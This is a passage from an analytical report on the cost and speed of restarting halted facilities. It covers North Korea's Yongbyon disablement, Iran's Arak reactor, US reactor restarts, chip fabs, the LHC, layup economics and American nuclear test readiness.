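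After the quick restart of 2003, American officials wanted more than another simple freeze, so they developed the idea of disablement, which means reversibly damaging or removing parts so that a restart takes longer. North Korea shut down Yongbyon again in July 2007. In October it agreed to disable three plants there, in a deal with the United States, China, Japan, Russia and South Korea.

The United States and North Korea disagreed about how much damage to do at Yongbyon. The United States had considered nearly permanent steps, such as spreading gadolinium, which absorbs neutrons, among the reactor's graphite blocks, or pumping hydrochloric acid through the reprocessing plant. North Korea argued that destroying equipment amounted to dismantling it and belonged in a later agreement. By September 2007 the chief American negotiator, Christopher Hill, was aiming to delay any restart by about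 a year.

Severe damage also had drawbacks for the inspecting side. Albright and Brannan noted that inspectors might need to examine the graphite to check how much plutonium the reactor had made. Filling the hot cells with concrete would have made them unusable but also harder to dismantle safely.

Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, inspected the work on 14 February 2008. The table lists the main actions. The estimates for the fuel and the control-rod drives come from Albright and Brannan, and the others from Hecker's *Report of Visit to the Democratic People’s Republic of North Korea (DPRK)* (2008).

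| Plant | Agreed action | Time to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor | Unload the 8,000 fuel rods | 6 to 12 months, to make a new load |
| Reactor | Remove the wooden interior of the cooling tower | A year according to the chief engineer, probably much less |
| Reactor | Remove the drives that move the control rods | At most 6 to 12 months |
| Fuel plant | Remove tanks, furnaces and lathes | Close to a year, to prepare a load from stored rods |
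| Reprocessing plant | Cut two of four steam lines and remove machinery that moves and cuts spent fuel | A matter of months |

Crews could reverse several steps at once, so the total delay would be shorter than the sum of these delays. Hecker estimated that North Korea could restart the whole complex in 6 to 12 months from the state he saw, or in 12 to 18 months if it first finished unloading the reactor and gave up its new fuel.

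North Korea counted 10 of 12 disablement actions as complete, while the Americans, using a different list, counted 8 of 11. The reactor still held most of its fuel, and the control-rod drives had to stay until it was empty. Workers had been removing 80 fuel rods a day, but North Korea cut the rate to 30 because it had received only 200,000 of the million tons of fuel oil, or its equivalent, that the five other countries had promised. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *North Korea and Its Nuclear Program* (2008) quotes a North Korean official as saying, "We are adjusting the speed of disablement to the speed of the five parties". The committee's staff confirmed that the oil was late.

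Slow unloading let North Korea respond to late deliveries without breaking the agreement. It also kept the restart time short while the country waited, since the rods still in the reactor would not need replacing.

### A deliberate hedge

Hecker concluded that North Korea's leaders had decided to end plutonium production permanently if the other countries kept their promises. He also found that they had "retained a hedge" in case the agreement failed. Workers had stored the removed equipment, and North Korea refused to disable its new fuel rods, which contained almost 100 tonnes of uranium. Bending the rods would have added several months to the restart time, and selling them would have added about a year. South Korea offered to buy them in January 2009, but North Korea apparently asked far too much.

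The hedge did not prove bad faith. A government that meant to keep the agreement would still have wanted protection in case the oil stopped coming, as it had in 2002, so it would have stored the same equipment and kept the same fuel as one that planned to restart. Hecker could estimate how long a restart would take, but to judge North Korea's intentions, he had to rely on what its officials told him and how well they cooperated.

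### Banning maintenance

Albright and Brannan proposed that North Korea stop maintaining the disabled plants, except where safety required it. They based this on what happened after the freeze, when the reactor restarted quickly after eight years of maintenance but the neglected fuel plant needed new equipment. If nobody maintained the reactor, it would take longer to restart with each passing year, without further negotiation.

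A maintenance ban reverses the usual purpose of layup. TVA paid to keep pipes dry and water clean at Browns Ferry 1 so that it could run the reactor again, whereas North Korea's rivals wanted its equipment to decay. Such a ban costs little, but inspectors have to distinguish forbidden repairs from legitimate safety work.

North Korea seems to have accepted much of this. In August 2007 its staff could maintain equipment outside the sealed areas of the reprocessing plant but not inside them. By February 2008, Yongbyon officials told Hecker that they could not maintain any equipment and would eventually lose the ability to restart.

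The reprocessing plant still needed attention, however, because it held about 80 cubic metres of highly radioactive liquid waste. Hecker expected that North Korea would have to run the plant again within about a year to treat it. Banning all activity would have created a safety hazard, but allowing waste treatment would have put part of the plant back into operation.

Unloading the reactor's spent fuel delayed a restart, but it also brought the 10 to 12 kg of plutonium in that fuel a step closer to reprocessing. Hecker wanted North Korea to reprocess the fuel under IAEA supervision and ship out the plutonium, which would be far easier to move than 50 tonnes of corroding, radioactive rods. The United States had opposed that option. It would have put more weapons-usable plutonium in North Korean hands for a time and delayed the disablement of the reprocessing plant.

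### The cooling tower and the second restart

On 27 June 2008 North Korea blew up the reactor's cooling tower as a gesture of goodwill, allegedly in return for $2.5 million from the United States. Workers had already stripped out the interior, so the explosion destroyed only the shell. The talks then stalled over the fuel oil and how fully North Korea had declared its nuclear activities. In April 2009, after the UN Security Council condemned a rocket launch, North Korea abandoned the agreement and expelled the inspectors again.

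North Korea started with the stored fuel, as it had in 2003. In early November 2009, less than seven months after the agreement ended, it announced that it had finished reprocessing the fuel rods from the reactor. That timing was consistent with Hecker's estimate that North Korea could undo the disabling of the reprocessing plant within months.

The reactor took much longer to restart. When Hecker visited in November 2010, the chief engineer told him it was on standby. Hecker said many people in the West thought it would never run again, and the engineer replied that they had thought the same in 2003. Satellite images first showed signs that it was running in August 2013, more than four years after the agreement collapsed.

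Braun and colleagues are unsure why the restart took so long. The reactor may have lacked adequate cooling until North Korea built a pump house for a new reactor next door. If so, destroying the tower, which many people might have thought merely symbolic, delayed the restart more than any of the steps in the table. But North Korea may also have been in no hurry, because by 2010 it had another way to make bomb material. On the same visit, it showed Hecker a modern centrifuge plant for enriching uranium.

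In February 2008 North Korean officials had told Hecker that they had no enrichment programme. Inspectors could confirm that the plutonium plants were idle, but their seals and cameras could not detect work at sites that North Korea had not declared. To judge how soon North Korea could build more weapons, a rival needed to know about both the plutonium plants and any undeclared sites.

North Korea now makes both plutonium and enriched uranium. *IAEA discovers new uranium enrichment facility in North Korea* reports that the old reactor is probably in its seventh cycle of irradiating fuel. The newer reactor has probably also been producing plutonium (Institute for Science and International Security, *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea's Yongbyon Site*, 2025). In September 2026 the IAEA reported a new enrichment building at Yongbyon with room for up to 28 cascades, or linked groups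 of centrifuges (Reuters, *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says*, 2026). By late October, North Korea had also finished the outside of an extension to the original centrifuge plant (ABC News, *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility*, 2026). IAEA inspectors have not returned since 2009, so the agency relies on satellite images and published material. In April 2026 the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, cited an estimate that North Korea has a few dozen warheads (Euronews, 2026).

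A more thorough disablement would cost far less than a full clean-up. 38 North's *A How-To Guide for Disabling and Dismantling Yongbyon*, written before a 2019 summit, estimated that 50 to 75 American specialists could make the main plutonium and enrichment plants unusable in less than a year for $4 million to $6 million. They would fill equipment with concrete and cut up the centrifuge systems. Disabling the reactor would cost another $3 million. Dismantling the plants afterwards would take years and cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

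### Iran's stored centrifuges and the Arak reactor

Iran's 2015 agreement with six world powers was explicitly meant to lengthen Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to enrich enough uranium for one weapon, to at least a year. Before the deal, American officials estimated it at two to three months.

Iran took roughly two-thirds of its approximately 19,000 centrifuges out of service and stored them at its Natanz enrichment site under IAEA monitoring. The agreement also reduced Iran's stockpile, whereas the Yongbyon deal had left North Korea's in place. Iran sent most of its enriched uranium to Russia and agreed to keep no more than 300 kg, enriched to a level suitable only for reactor fuel.

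The deal was harsher on the unfinished Arak reactor, because its original design could have produced enough plutonium for one or two weapons a year. In January 2016 Iran removed the reactor's core vessel and filled it with concrete. Iran was then to rebuild the reactor, with foreign help, to a design that would make much less plutonium.

The United States left the deal in May 2018. Iran stayed within the main limits for another year, then exceeded the uranium cap in July 2019. It brought centrifuges back into use and added more advanced models. By April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, close to the level used in weapons. In February 2023 a senior Pentagon official, Colin Kahl, estimated that Iran could make enough material for a bomb in about 12 days, down from about a year in 2018.

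Arak was still not operating when Israel bombed it in June 2025, more than nine years after Iran had filled its reactor vessel with concrete. Reinstalling an intact centrifuge takes far less work than replacing a ruined reactor vessel, so the concrete probably explains part of the difference. Iran also had less reason to hurry at Arak, since enrichment offered a faster route to a bomb. The concrete may have been less of an obstacle than it seemed, because Iran had secretly bought spare tubes for the reactor, as the head of its nuclear programme, Ali Akbar Salehi, revealed in January 2019.

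The Israeli and American bombing of June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% when the attacks began, enough for about ten weapons if enriched further. The agency cannot establish how much of this uranium remains or where it is, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). Iran came under attack again in 2026, and the head of the IAEA (2026) briefed its board on the new strikes in March.

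Inspectors have also never seen the enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. They had planned to visit the next day, but the bombing started that day. The IAEA does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reported that on 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran had still not let inspectors return to any of the sites bombed in 2025.

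## What holding and restarting cost across the cases

Owners seldom publish what an idle facility costs them each year. The best figures come from Portsmouth and the Fast Flux Test Facility, because the US government paid for their standby. Restart costs are easier to find, though many include improvements to the plant.

In the table, "est." marks a forecast or a figure calculated from partial data, and a dash marks missing data. Restart time runs from the decision or application to restart, from the accident, or, for Yongbyon, from the end of each agreement, unless a cell gives another starting point.

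| Case | State while idle | Years idle | Holding cost per year | Restart cost | Restart time | Restarted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palisades | In decommissioning | 4.5 so far | — | $1.8 billion (est.) | Over 4 years so far | Not by end of November 2026 |
| Crane | In decommissioning | 7 so far | — | $1.6 billion (est.) | About 3 years (est.) | Due in 2027 |
| Browns Ferry 1 | Layup, licence kept | 22 | — | $1.84 billion | 5 years | Yes |
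| Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 | Licensed and staffed | Almost 14 | — | Over $7 billion for the whole site | Over 12 years | Yes |
| Portsmouth | Cold standby | 4 | $80 million (est.) | — | 18–24 months (est.) | No |
| Fast Flux Test Facility | Standby, coolant hot | 9 | $30–60 million (est.) | Over $284 million (est.) | — | No |
| Micron's memory lines, 2022–24 | Up to 30% fewer wafers started | 1.3 | $222 million in the costliest quarter (partial) | — | Months | Mostly |
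| Intel Fab 42 | Empty shell | 7 | — | $7 billion, to equip it | Over 3 years | Yes |
| Samsung Austin, 2021 | Emergency stop | 0.1 | — | $270–360 million in damage | 5–6 weeks | Yes |
| Renesas Naka, 2021 | Fire damage | 0.3 | — | — | 97 days | Yes |
| LHC, 2008–09 | One sector damaged | 1.2 | — | Up to 35 million francs (est.) | 14 months | Yes, at half energy |
| LHC, 2019–22 | Warm | 3 | — | — | 19 months from the start of cooling | Yes |
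| LHC, winter 2025–26 | Cold | 0.25 | Up to €23 million, electricity only (est.) | — | 2 months from the first protons | Yes |
| Yongbyon reactor, 1994–2003 | Sealed but maintained | 8 | — | — | Weeks | Yes |
| Yongbyon reactor, 2007–13 | Disabled | 6 | — | — | Over 4 years | Yes |

The rows are only roughly comparable, and the amounts are not adjusted for inflation. The restart costs cover different kinds of work. TVA's $1.84 billion paid for a reactor that could run longer and at higher power, TEPCO paid for earthquake and tsunami protection that upkeep would not have provided, and Intel was equipping Fab 42 for the first time. The holding costs differ too, since Portsmouth's include a contractor's overheads and CERN's cover only electricity.

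The table also leaves out lost output, which is often the largest cost. TVA expected Browns Ferry 1 to save it nearly $800 million in its first year, ten times what a year of standby cost at Portsmouth. An owner who is sure they will want a plant back can therefore lose far more from a slow restart than from spending generously on upkeep.

### Shares of running and replacement cost

Keeping the Fast Flux Test Facility on standby cost between a third and two-thirds as much as running the reactor. Martin and Brandão's *Oversupply of Offshore Drilling Rigs and Optimal Strategy* puts the share at about 12% for a deep-water drilling ship. The reactor still needed hot sodium and qualified staff, whereas the owner of a ship in long-term layup dismisses its working crew. The LHC is nearer the expensive end because its cooling system still draws 72% of its full power in economy mode.

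Restarting a reactor costs much less than building a new one. Live in the Future, a blog, compares the $1.92 million per megawatt that Constellation expects to spend at Crane with $15.67 million for Vogtle 3 and 4, the newest American reactors. The Crane restart is therefore about one-eighth of the price, and Palisades is about one-seventh. EconoTimes' *DOE Lists Up to $4.42 Billion in Loans* puts the combined capacity of the three American restarts at 2,250 megawatts, so the federal loans on offer come to just under $2 million per megawatt, though this figure is a limit on lending rather than the cost of the restarts.

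Comparing the restarts with Vogtle makes them look better than they should, because Vogtle went $17 billion over budget. A new reactor should also last longer than a restarted one. Holtec expects at least 30 more years from Palisades, World Nuclear News reports. If a new reactor ran for 60 years, the restart would still cost less than a third as much per year of service.

### Why a halted plant stays halted

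Economists have studied this problem since Jan Mossin asked in 1968 when a shipowner should lay up a vessel and when to bring it back. *Nordic Nugget* (Paxson, 2016) reworks Mossin's example. Running the ship costs 25 per period, keeping it laid up costs 5, and revenue moves up and down at random. At a revenue of 20, the owner loses 5 either way, so if switching were free, the owner would sail when revenue was above 20 and lay up the ship when it was below.

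But laying the ship up and reactivating it costs 288 in total. An owner who reactivates at a revenue of 21 is better off by only 1 per period and would need 288 periods to recover the money, during which revenue could easily fall again. The owner therefore waits for higher revenue. An owner whose ship is already sailing also puts up with some losses, since laying it up means paying to reactivate it later. In Mossin's solution, the two thresholds lie above and below 20 by the cube root of three-quarters of the switching cost. That cube root is 6 here, so the owner lays the ship up when revenue falls to 14 and reactivates it when revenue rises to 26.

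Between those prices, the owner leaves the ship as it is, whether sailing or idle. Economists call this hysteresis, meaning that the owner's decision depends on the ship's history as well as on current prices. A plant that closed when prices fell can therefore stay closed after prices return to their old level.

Because of the cube root, even small switching costs open a wide gap. Cutting the switching cost to 48, a sixth of the original, leaves the gap between the thresholds more than half as wide. Uncertainty also widens the gap. Doubling the variance of revenue moves the thresholds to about 10.5 and 29.5. Lower holding costs, by contrast, make halts longer. If keeping the ship laid up cost nothing, the owner would lay up at 19 and reactivate only at 31, and the ship would be idle 38% of the time instead of 26%.

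Brennan and Schwartz (1985) applied this kind of reasoning to a mine that the owner could suspend and reopen. Dixit (1989) then solved the problem for a price that moves continuously by random percentages. Sødal's *Entry, Exit and Scrapping Decisions with Investment Lags* (2001) gives numbers for a firm whose restart cost equals one year's running cost. If the price never varied, the firm would start up at any price at least 2.5% above running cost, which is just enough to cover interest on the restart cost. With a typical yearly variation of 20%, the firm waits to start until the price is 40% above running cost, and stops only when the price is 25% below it.

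A long restart time changes when a firm starts producing and when it stops. In Sødal's figures, a firm that needs six years to start producing begins when the price is about 15% above running cost, because waiting for a higher price would mean missing years of good sales. It keeps running until the price is a third below cost, because restarting would take another six years.

Dixit and Pindyck (1994) set out the full choice. An owner can invest, mothball, reactivate or scrap, and each step has its own threshold. Martin and Brandão calculate them for a drilling ship that costs $125,000 a day to run:

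| Step | Daily revenue at which it pays |
|---|---|
| Build a new ship | $384,000 or more |
| Reactivate an idle ship | $203,000 or more |
| Mothball a working ship | $69,000 or less |
| Scrap a mothballed ship | $61,000 or less |

In December 2018, when Martin and Brandão did their study, the average drilling ship earned about $114,000 a day, and 52 of the world's 109 ships were idle. In their model, that rate was too low to justify restarting an idle ship but high enough to keep a working one running at a loss. They took their costs from industry websites, so the exact thresholds for idling and restarting are only illustrative.

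Mothballing is not always worth it. In the same model, a new ship costs $346.5 million, reactivation $60 million and upkeep about $5.5 million a year. If reactivation cost more than about $85 million, or upkeep more than about $7 million a year, the owner should scrap a failing ship at once. Mothballing is also not worthwhile if revenue varies by less than about 30% a year, because a recovery large enough to justify the expense is too unlikely.

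The theory fits several of the commercial halts. TVA knew how to restart Browns Ferry 1 by 1995 but waited until demand had grown. Micron could raise production again cheaply, so its main lines filled up soon after the market recovered. Constellation and Holtec both have agreements to sell their power for about 20 years or more, which removes much of the risk that prices will fall after the owner has paid for a restart.

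Mossin's theory of layup fits less well where one company's halt affects the price. Paxson points out that it ignores the effect of widespread layup on freight rates. Three companies make nearly all DRAM, so their production cuts helped raise the price, which helped end the cuts. The theory applies even less to Yongbyon or the LHC, where nobody was waiting for a market price.

### How long holding is worth paying for

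A simpler calculation gives the longest halt for which holding beats scrapping. Suppose an owner pays M each year to hold a plant and learns after T years whether anyone wants it back. With interest at rate r, the payments will by then have grown to M(e^(rT) − 1)/r. With probability p, a restart is worthwhile, and the owner spends R on it instead of I on a new plant. The expected saving is p(I − R). Holding beats scrapping as long as

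p(I − R) > M(e^(rT) − 1)/r

which gives a limit of

T = ln(1 + rp(I − R)/M)/r

Suppose a plant would cost $10 billion to rebuild and $1.5 billion to restart, holding it costs $100 million a year, and interest is 5%. If the owner is certain to want the plant back, the term added to 1 inside the logarithm is 4.25, and the limit is about 33 years. If the probability that the owner will want it back is only 0.2, the term is 0.85 and the limit is about 12 years. Doubling the holding cost at that probability would cut the limit to about 7 years.

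Restart costs rarely stay constant. Two estimates for the Fast Flux Test Facility, made seven years apart, imply growth of 5–6% a year after inflation, though workers had begun deactivating the reactor between the two estimates. If R grows at 5% a year, the limits in the example fall from 33 and 12 years to about 25 and 11. At 10%, they fall to about 16 and 9.5. Rising restart costs shorten the limit most for an owner who is confident of restarting, because that owner would otherwise wait longest.

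Dismantling costs have the opposite effect. A drilling ship is worth about $31 million as scrap, whereas a reactor's owner has to pay to dismantle it. At 5% interest, postponing a $1 billion dismantling bill saves $50 million a year, half the holding cost in the example. With p at 0.2, this raises the limit from 12 years to at least 20. The owner therefore has a reason to keep a reactor in standby even when a restart is unlikely.

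At Portsmouth's rate of $80 million a year, five years of standby would cost about $450 million with interest. If a new enrichment plant would have cost $2 billion more than a restart, standby was worth paying for only if the chance of needing the plant was above about 23%. This calculation leaves out the harm that a fuel shortage would have done in the meantime, which was the main reason for the programme. The option of leaving the Fast Flux Test Facility in standby for 35 years looks far worse, because its $1.4 billion cost would have grown to $3.8 billion by the end.

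An owner who has waited nine years and expects an answer within two should ignore the money already spent and weigh only the next two years' cost against the possible saving. Waiting for each new study of the Fast Flux Test Facility could therefore seem worthwhile even as the total cost grew, and the mistake, if there was one, was to keep expecting an answer soon.

Exelon neither kept Crane ready nor scrapped it straight away. For an owner in that position, better upkeep makes a restart cheaper, but this saves much less than avoiding the cost of a new reactor. Keeping Crane's whole staff for five years would have cost about $340 million with interest. Even if that had eliminated the $1.6 billion restart cost, it would have paid for itself only if the chance of a restart was above about 21%, ignoring the value of restarting sooner. In 2019, with cheap gas and no buyer like Microsoft, Exelon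 had little reason to think a restart was that likely.

### Did holding money shorten restarts?

Browns Ferry 1 and Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6, the best-kept of the power reactors, took longer to restart than Constellation expects to need at Crane, which nobody had kept ready. This is mostly because TVA and TEPCO had much more to build, and TEPCO also had to win consent.

Comparing the same machine in two states is fairer. The LHC restarted far sooner when its magnets had stayed cold, as did the Yongbyon reactor when it had been maintained instead of disabled. Other causes may explain part of each difference, but the differences are large enough to suggest that upkeep saves time when the owner wants the same facility back and the requirements haven't changed.

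Portsmouth should have been the best test, since the government paid specifically for a quick restart there, but nobody ever tried one.

### Equipment, people, permission or demand

Lack of demand explains at least part of the idle time in six of the 15 halts: Crane, Browns Ferry 1, Portsmouth, the Fast Flux Test Facility, Micron's lines and Fab 42. It is the most common reason long halts continued, and it is also why Portsmouth and the Fast Flux Test Facility never restarted.

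Once an owner had decided to restart, equipment was usually the last thing to be ready. Holtec International reported that 26 former operators at Palisades had requalified by the end of 2024. That was well before the NRC gave its approval, and repairs continued for about a year after the approval. Equipment also determined how long restarting took at the LHC and at the fabs that stopped after accidents.

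Getting permission to restart was the main obstacle at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa and took almost two years at Palisades. An owner can often repair the plant while waiting for permission, so a long review does not always delay the restart by its full length.

A shortage of people is not clearly the last obstacle to restarting in any of these cases, but staffing probably matters more than that suggests. Operators train during the repairs, so a shortage becomes visible only if the equipment is ready first. Inexperienced staff can also slow the repairs, which an outsider would see as an equipment problem. Palisades was fortunate that so many former operators were willing to return after two years, since many would have retired after ten.

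### The facilities that never came back

Restart costs are known only for plants that owners chose to restart, and owners choose plants that are in good condition, as Crane was when it closed, or that somebody badly wants. Nobody calculates the cost of restarting a dismantled reactor. A typical closed reactor would therefore probably cost more to restart than Crane or Palisades, if anyone could restart it at all.

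The same problem affects the evidence on upkeep. CERN keeps its magnets cold in winter because it plans to use them again in the spring, and it would hurry to restart them even if they had warmed up. Owners who expect to restart spend more on upkeep and also try harder to restart quickly, so a link between upkeep spending and faster restarts does not prove that the spending saved time.

Japan's record is a better guide to the odds of a restart than the table above, because Japan's halt stopped every reactor in the country, including those with poor prospects. Owners have so far restarted 15 of the 54. In the table, 11 of 15 halts ended in a restart, partly because the table includes accidents at fabs and routine stops at the LHC. An owner who took p from the table would hold the $10 billion plant in the example for up to 28 years, compared with about 16 using Japan's record so far.

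## Fast restart against the credibility of a halt

An owner who can restart a plant quickly loses less by stopping it, but also loses less by breaking a promise to keep it stopped, since the plant could be running again before anyone else can react. Under a treaty, the upkeep that prepares a plant for an agreed restart also prepares it for a forbidden one.

### When others can enforce a halt

Suppose a country decides to break an agreed halt. Its rivals have to notice, agree on a response and carry it out. In the meantime, the country has to restart the plant and run it until it has whatever the halt was meant to prevent. The rivals can enforce the halt only if

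detection time + response time < restart time + time from restart to the forbidden result

The right-hand side is the breakout time. Both sides count from the day the forbidden work begins.

A hypothetical plant needs three months of operation to make enough material for a bomb. Inspectors would notice forbidden work after one month, and other governments would need six more months to stop it. The plant could be frozen (left intact but sealed) or disabled (with important parts removed).

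| | Frozen plant | Disabled plant |
|---|---|---|
| Restart time | 1 month | 12 months |
| Restart to forbidden result | 3 months | 3 months |
| Breakout time | 4 months | 15 months |
| Detection plus response | 7 months | 7 months |
| Margin for the rivals | 3 months too late | 8 months to spare |

In this example, any restart time above four months would be enough, so disabling the plant for a full year delays the owner more than the rivals need. For each month sooner that inspectors can detect a restart, the owner can keep the plant a month closer to restarting without making the halt less enforceable. If the inspectors left and satellite images took nine months to reveal the work, even the disabled plant would fail the test.

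Breakout time has to be measured by the fastest route to a bomb. If the country could turn a stock of material into a bomb in two months at another site, its breakout time would be two months whatever anyone did to the plant. The spent fuel at Yongbyon was a stock of this kind.

Passing the test also doesn't mean that anyone will act. When North Korea expelled its inspectors at the end of 2002, detection was immediate. But other governments had no response that they were willing to use and that would have stopped the reprocessing, so a longer restart time would only have delayed it.

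### American nuclear testing

For more than 30 years, the United States has halted nuclear testing while maintaining a policy of staying ready to resume it. By its own count, it carried out 1,054 nuclear test explosions between 1945 and 1992, 928 of them at a site in Nevada, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025). A 1992 law suspended testing for nine months and required it to end by 30 September 1996 if other countries had stopped by then (Arms Control Today, 2019). Engineers in Nevada had Icecap, a test of a British warhead, ready in the spring of 1993 but never carried it out.

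In 1993 President Bill Clinton extended the moratorium and told the Department of Energy to protect its ability to resume testing. He set a goal of being able to test 24 to 36 months after a presidential decision, and that is still the goal.

Promises of this kind had helped to win support for a test ban 30 years earlier. The United States and the Soviet Union had stopped testing in 1958 without a treaty, and the Soviet Union resumed in 1961. In January 1963, during talks on a ban, Kennedy put off some tests but said the country was keeping its readiness to resume "at any time" (Kennedy 1963, *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada*). He added that it would not accept an indefinite moratorium again.

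The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff saw risks in it but supported it on four conditions, which became known as Safeguards. They wanted an aggressive programme of the tests that were still legal, well-kept weapons laboratories, better monitoring of other countries and the ability to resume atmospheric tests promptly. According to an earlier Congressional Research Service report, these Safeguards were key to getting the treaty through the Senate.

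Clinton tried the same approach with the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would ban all nuclear explosions. When he announced in August 1995 that he would seek a complete ban, he promised "concrete, specific safeguards", according to the White House's *Statement by the President* (1995). The Arms Control Association's *1999 CTBT Safeguards* gives the list he sent to the Senate in 1997. Safeguard B was to maintain laboratories that would attract and keep scientists. Safeguard C was to maintain the basic capability to resume testing if the United States ceased to be bound by the treaty.

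This time the promise wasn't enough, and the Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. The treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named countries have ratified it. Nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. The United States has therefore kept the readiness that was meant to accompany the treaty, although the treaty is not in force.

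### Why the estimates run from months to years

The National Academies of Sciences found in 2012 that environmental, health and safety rules did more to determine how soon the United States could test a nuclear weapon than engineering or the condition of the equipment. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Department of Energy agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, agrees that full compliance would lengthen the wait. It is currently instructed to be able to test a weapon from the existing stockpile within 36 months, with limited measuring equipment and on the assumption that someone will have overcome the legal obstacles.

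A source told CNN that lawsuits could make the wait much longer and that Nevada's government would have to agree (*Department of Energy officials to meet with White House*, 2025). According to the NNSA's plans, however, a president can declare a national emergency and waive the rules that apply. Legal procedure therefore gives a rival only weak assurance. Reviews and lawsuits are public, so they provide some notice, but the government they restrain can cancel much of the process.

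A crude test could come much sooner. Drew Walter, a Pentagon nuclear official, said that earlier NNSA heads had talked about a very quick test with limited diagnostics "within months" (Defense Daily's *DoE Could be Ready to Go With Minimal Nuke Test in Nevada*). CNN's source gave 36 months as the minimum for scientifically useful data. If the aim was only to "make the ground shake", the source said, the country could probably test sooner, but the test would have no purpose beyond political signalling.

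The two estimates imply two breakout times for the same site. A rival that fears what American designers could learn from new tests has about three years to respond, but a government that mainly wants to preserve the worldwide moratorium has only months, because any explosion would break it. The explosion is itself the forbidden result, so the last term in the test is zero and all the warning has to come from the restart time.

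The site's actual readiness is uncertain. The NNSA has had no separate budget for test readiness since the 2010 financial year. It relies on work that it does anyway, mainly subcritical experiments, in which high explosives shock weapon materials without causing a self-sustaining chain reaction. It did 34 of these between the start of the moratorium and May 2024, and wants to do three a year by the end of the decade. In 2022, Frankel, Scouras and Ullrich of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory concluded that the old test teams had dispersed and that most of the equipment and supporting infrastructure had fallen into disuse.

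If they are right, rivals have to plan for the readiness the United States declares, even though it may have less. Williams (2026), in *Testimony Statement of The Honorable Brandon M. Williams*, asked Congress for $4.6 billion for the research programme that includes the subcritical experiments. Most of that money pays for confidence in existing warheads, so the figure can't show what it costs to maintain test readiness, as the auditors' figure did for Portsmouth.

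### The moves towards testing in 2025 and 2026

Brandon Williams, who now heads the NNSA, told senators in April 2025 that he "would not advise" explosive testing (Liang (2025), in *No Need to Test, Says NNSA Nominee*). At the end of October, President Donald Trump announced that he had ordered nuclear weapons tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said a few days later that the tests would not involve nuclear explosions, according to the Associated Press (2025). CNN then reported that Wright, Williams and officials from the weapons laboratories planned to talk the White House out of explosive testing. An Energy Department spokesman disputed this and said the administration was exploring all options. By January 2026 Williams was saying that the decision was the president's (Salem (2026), in *NNSA’s Williams*).

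In a defence bill, Congress asked for a briefing on what a full-scale nuclear test would cost and how long it would take to prepare. Since 1992, the law has lifted the ban on testing if a foreign state tests, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have all tested since 1996. The legal ban had therefore already lost its force, and the moratorium continued because each president chose to keep it. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the bill would end the moratorium because it contained this exception, but the exception was already law.

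American officials also disagreed about whether rivals were still observing the halt. The director of the CIA said Russia and China had tested. Vice Admiral Richard Correll, since appointed to command the country's nuclear forces, told a Senate hearing that neither had conducted an explosive nuclear test. In April 2026 Williams cited State Department reporting that China had carried out explosive tests and tried to hide them. Some of the confusion comes from very small explosions, which break a complete ban but are hard to detect from abroad and could go unnoticed for years.

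Vladimir Putin responded on 5 November 2025 that Russia did not plan to abandon its commitments but would answer any full-scale test. He also asked officials for proposals on preparing Russian tests. In September 2026 the Russian foreign ministry was still calling Trump's order a direct threat to the moratorium (Zakharova, 2026, *Захарова выразила тревогу из-за подготовки США к ядерным испытаниям*). The United States does not appear to have held an explosive test since the order. The halt has survived so far, but the order made it less credible.

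### The case for staying ready

Supporters of readiness argue that governments agree more easily to a halt they can undo. A country that fears its rival will cheat takes a smaller risk by stopping if it can start again. The Joint Chiefs' 1963 bargain is good evidence for this, since their support was conditional and the Senate then approved the treaty. The 1999 vote shows that the bargain can fail. Critics can also answer that a treaty everyone can leave quickly will attract signatures partly because it restrains so little.

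Readiness to restart may also deter cheating. The Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan makes this argument about a world that has given up nuclear weapons in *Shared responsibilities for nuclear disarmament* (Sagan 2009). He accepts that former nuclear powers would be able to rearm, and that this could destabilise a crisis. But each would also know that others might rush to rearm if it did, so it would have little to gain. The British defence official Michael Quinlan had doubted that such "weaponless deterrence" would work, because it required too much foresight from too many governments. Sagan replied that a world with many nuclear arsenals requires at least as much foresight, and that mistakes there would do more harm.

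A third benefit of readiness is a safer restart. At Crane, Constellation had to rebuild the simulator and the operator workforce before anyone could run the reactor. A government that had let its nuclear test teams disperse and then wanted a test within months would be relying on inexperienced people working under pressure. Opponents of readiness can accept this and still argue for keeping the staff without keeping the plant ready. Subcritical experiments serve roughly that purpose, since they give weapons scientists practice without breaking the testing moratorium.

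### The case against

The simplest objection is that a fast restart is tempting to use. A leader who can restart something in months may do it in response to a week of foreign policy setbacks, whereas a decision that takes years to carry out has to survive second thoughts and perhaps an election. Trump's order fits this argument. He could easily announce tests because the country had officially been ready to hold them for 33 years, but a useful test would take long enough to prepare that officials had a practical argument against it. Defenders of readiness can reply that five presidents had the option during those 33 years and none used it.

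Readiness also creates people who would gain from a restart. The head of the data company Govini told Executive Gov that new tests would send "a shockwave of government funding" to builders and engineers of test sites. One former official of Trump's first administration has called for "immediate test readiness". That would mean more work for those builders and engineers whether or not a test followed. Local politicians and contractors also helped prolong standby at Portsmouth and the Fast Flux Test Facility.

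But in 2025, by CNN's account, some of the strongest opposition to nuclear testing came from the officials and laboratories that would have run the tests. They had other work, because decades of spending on supercomputers and experiments had given them a way to maintain warheads without explosions. A return to testing would have implied that this approach had failed. Staff whose only job is to wait for a restart have more reason to lobby for one.

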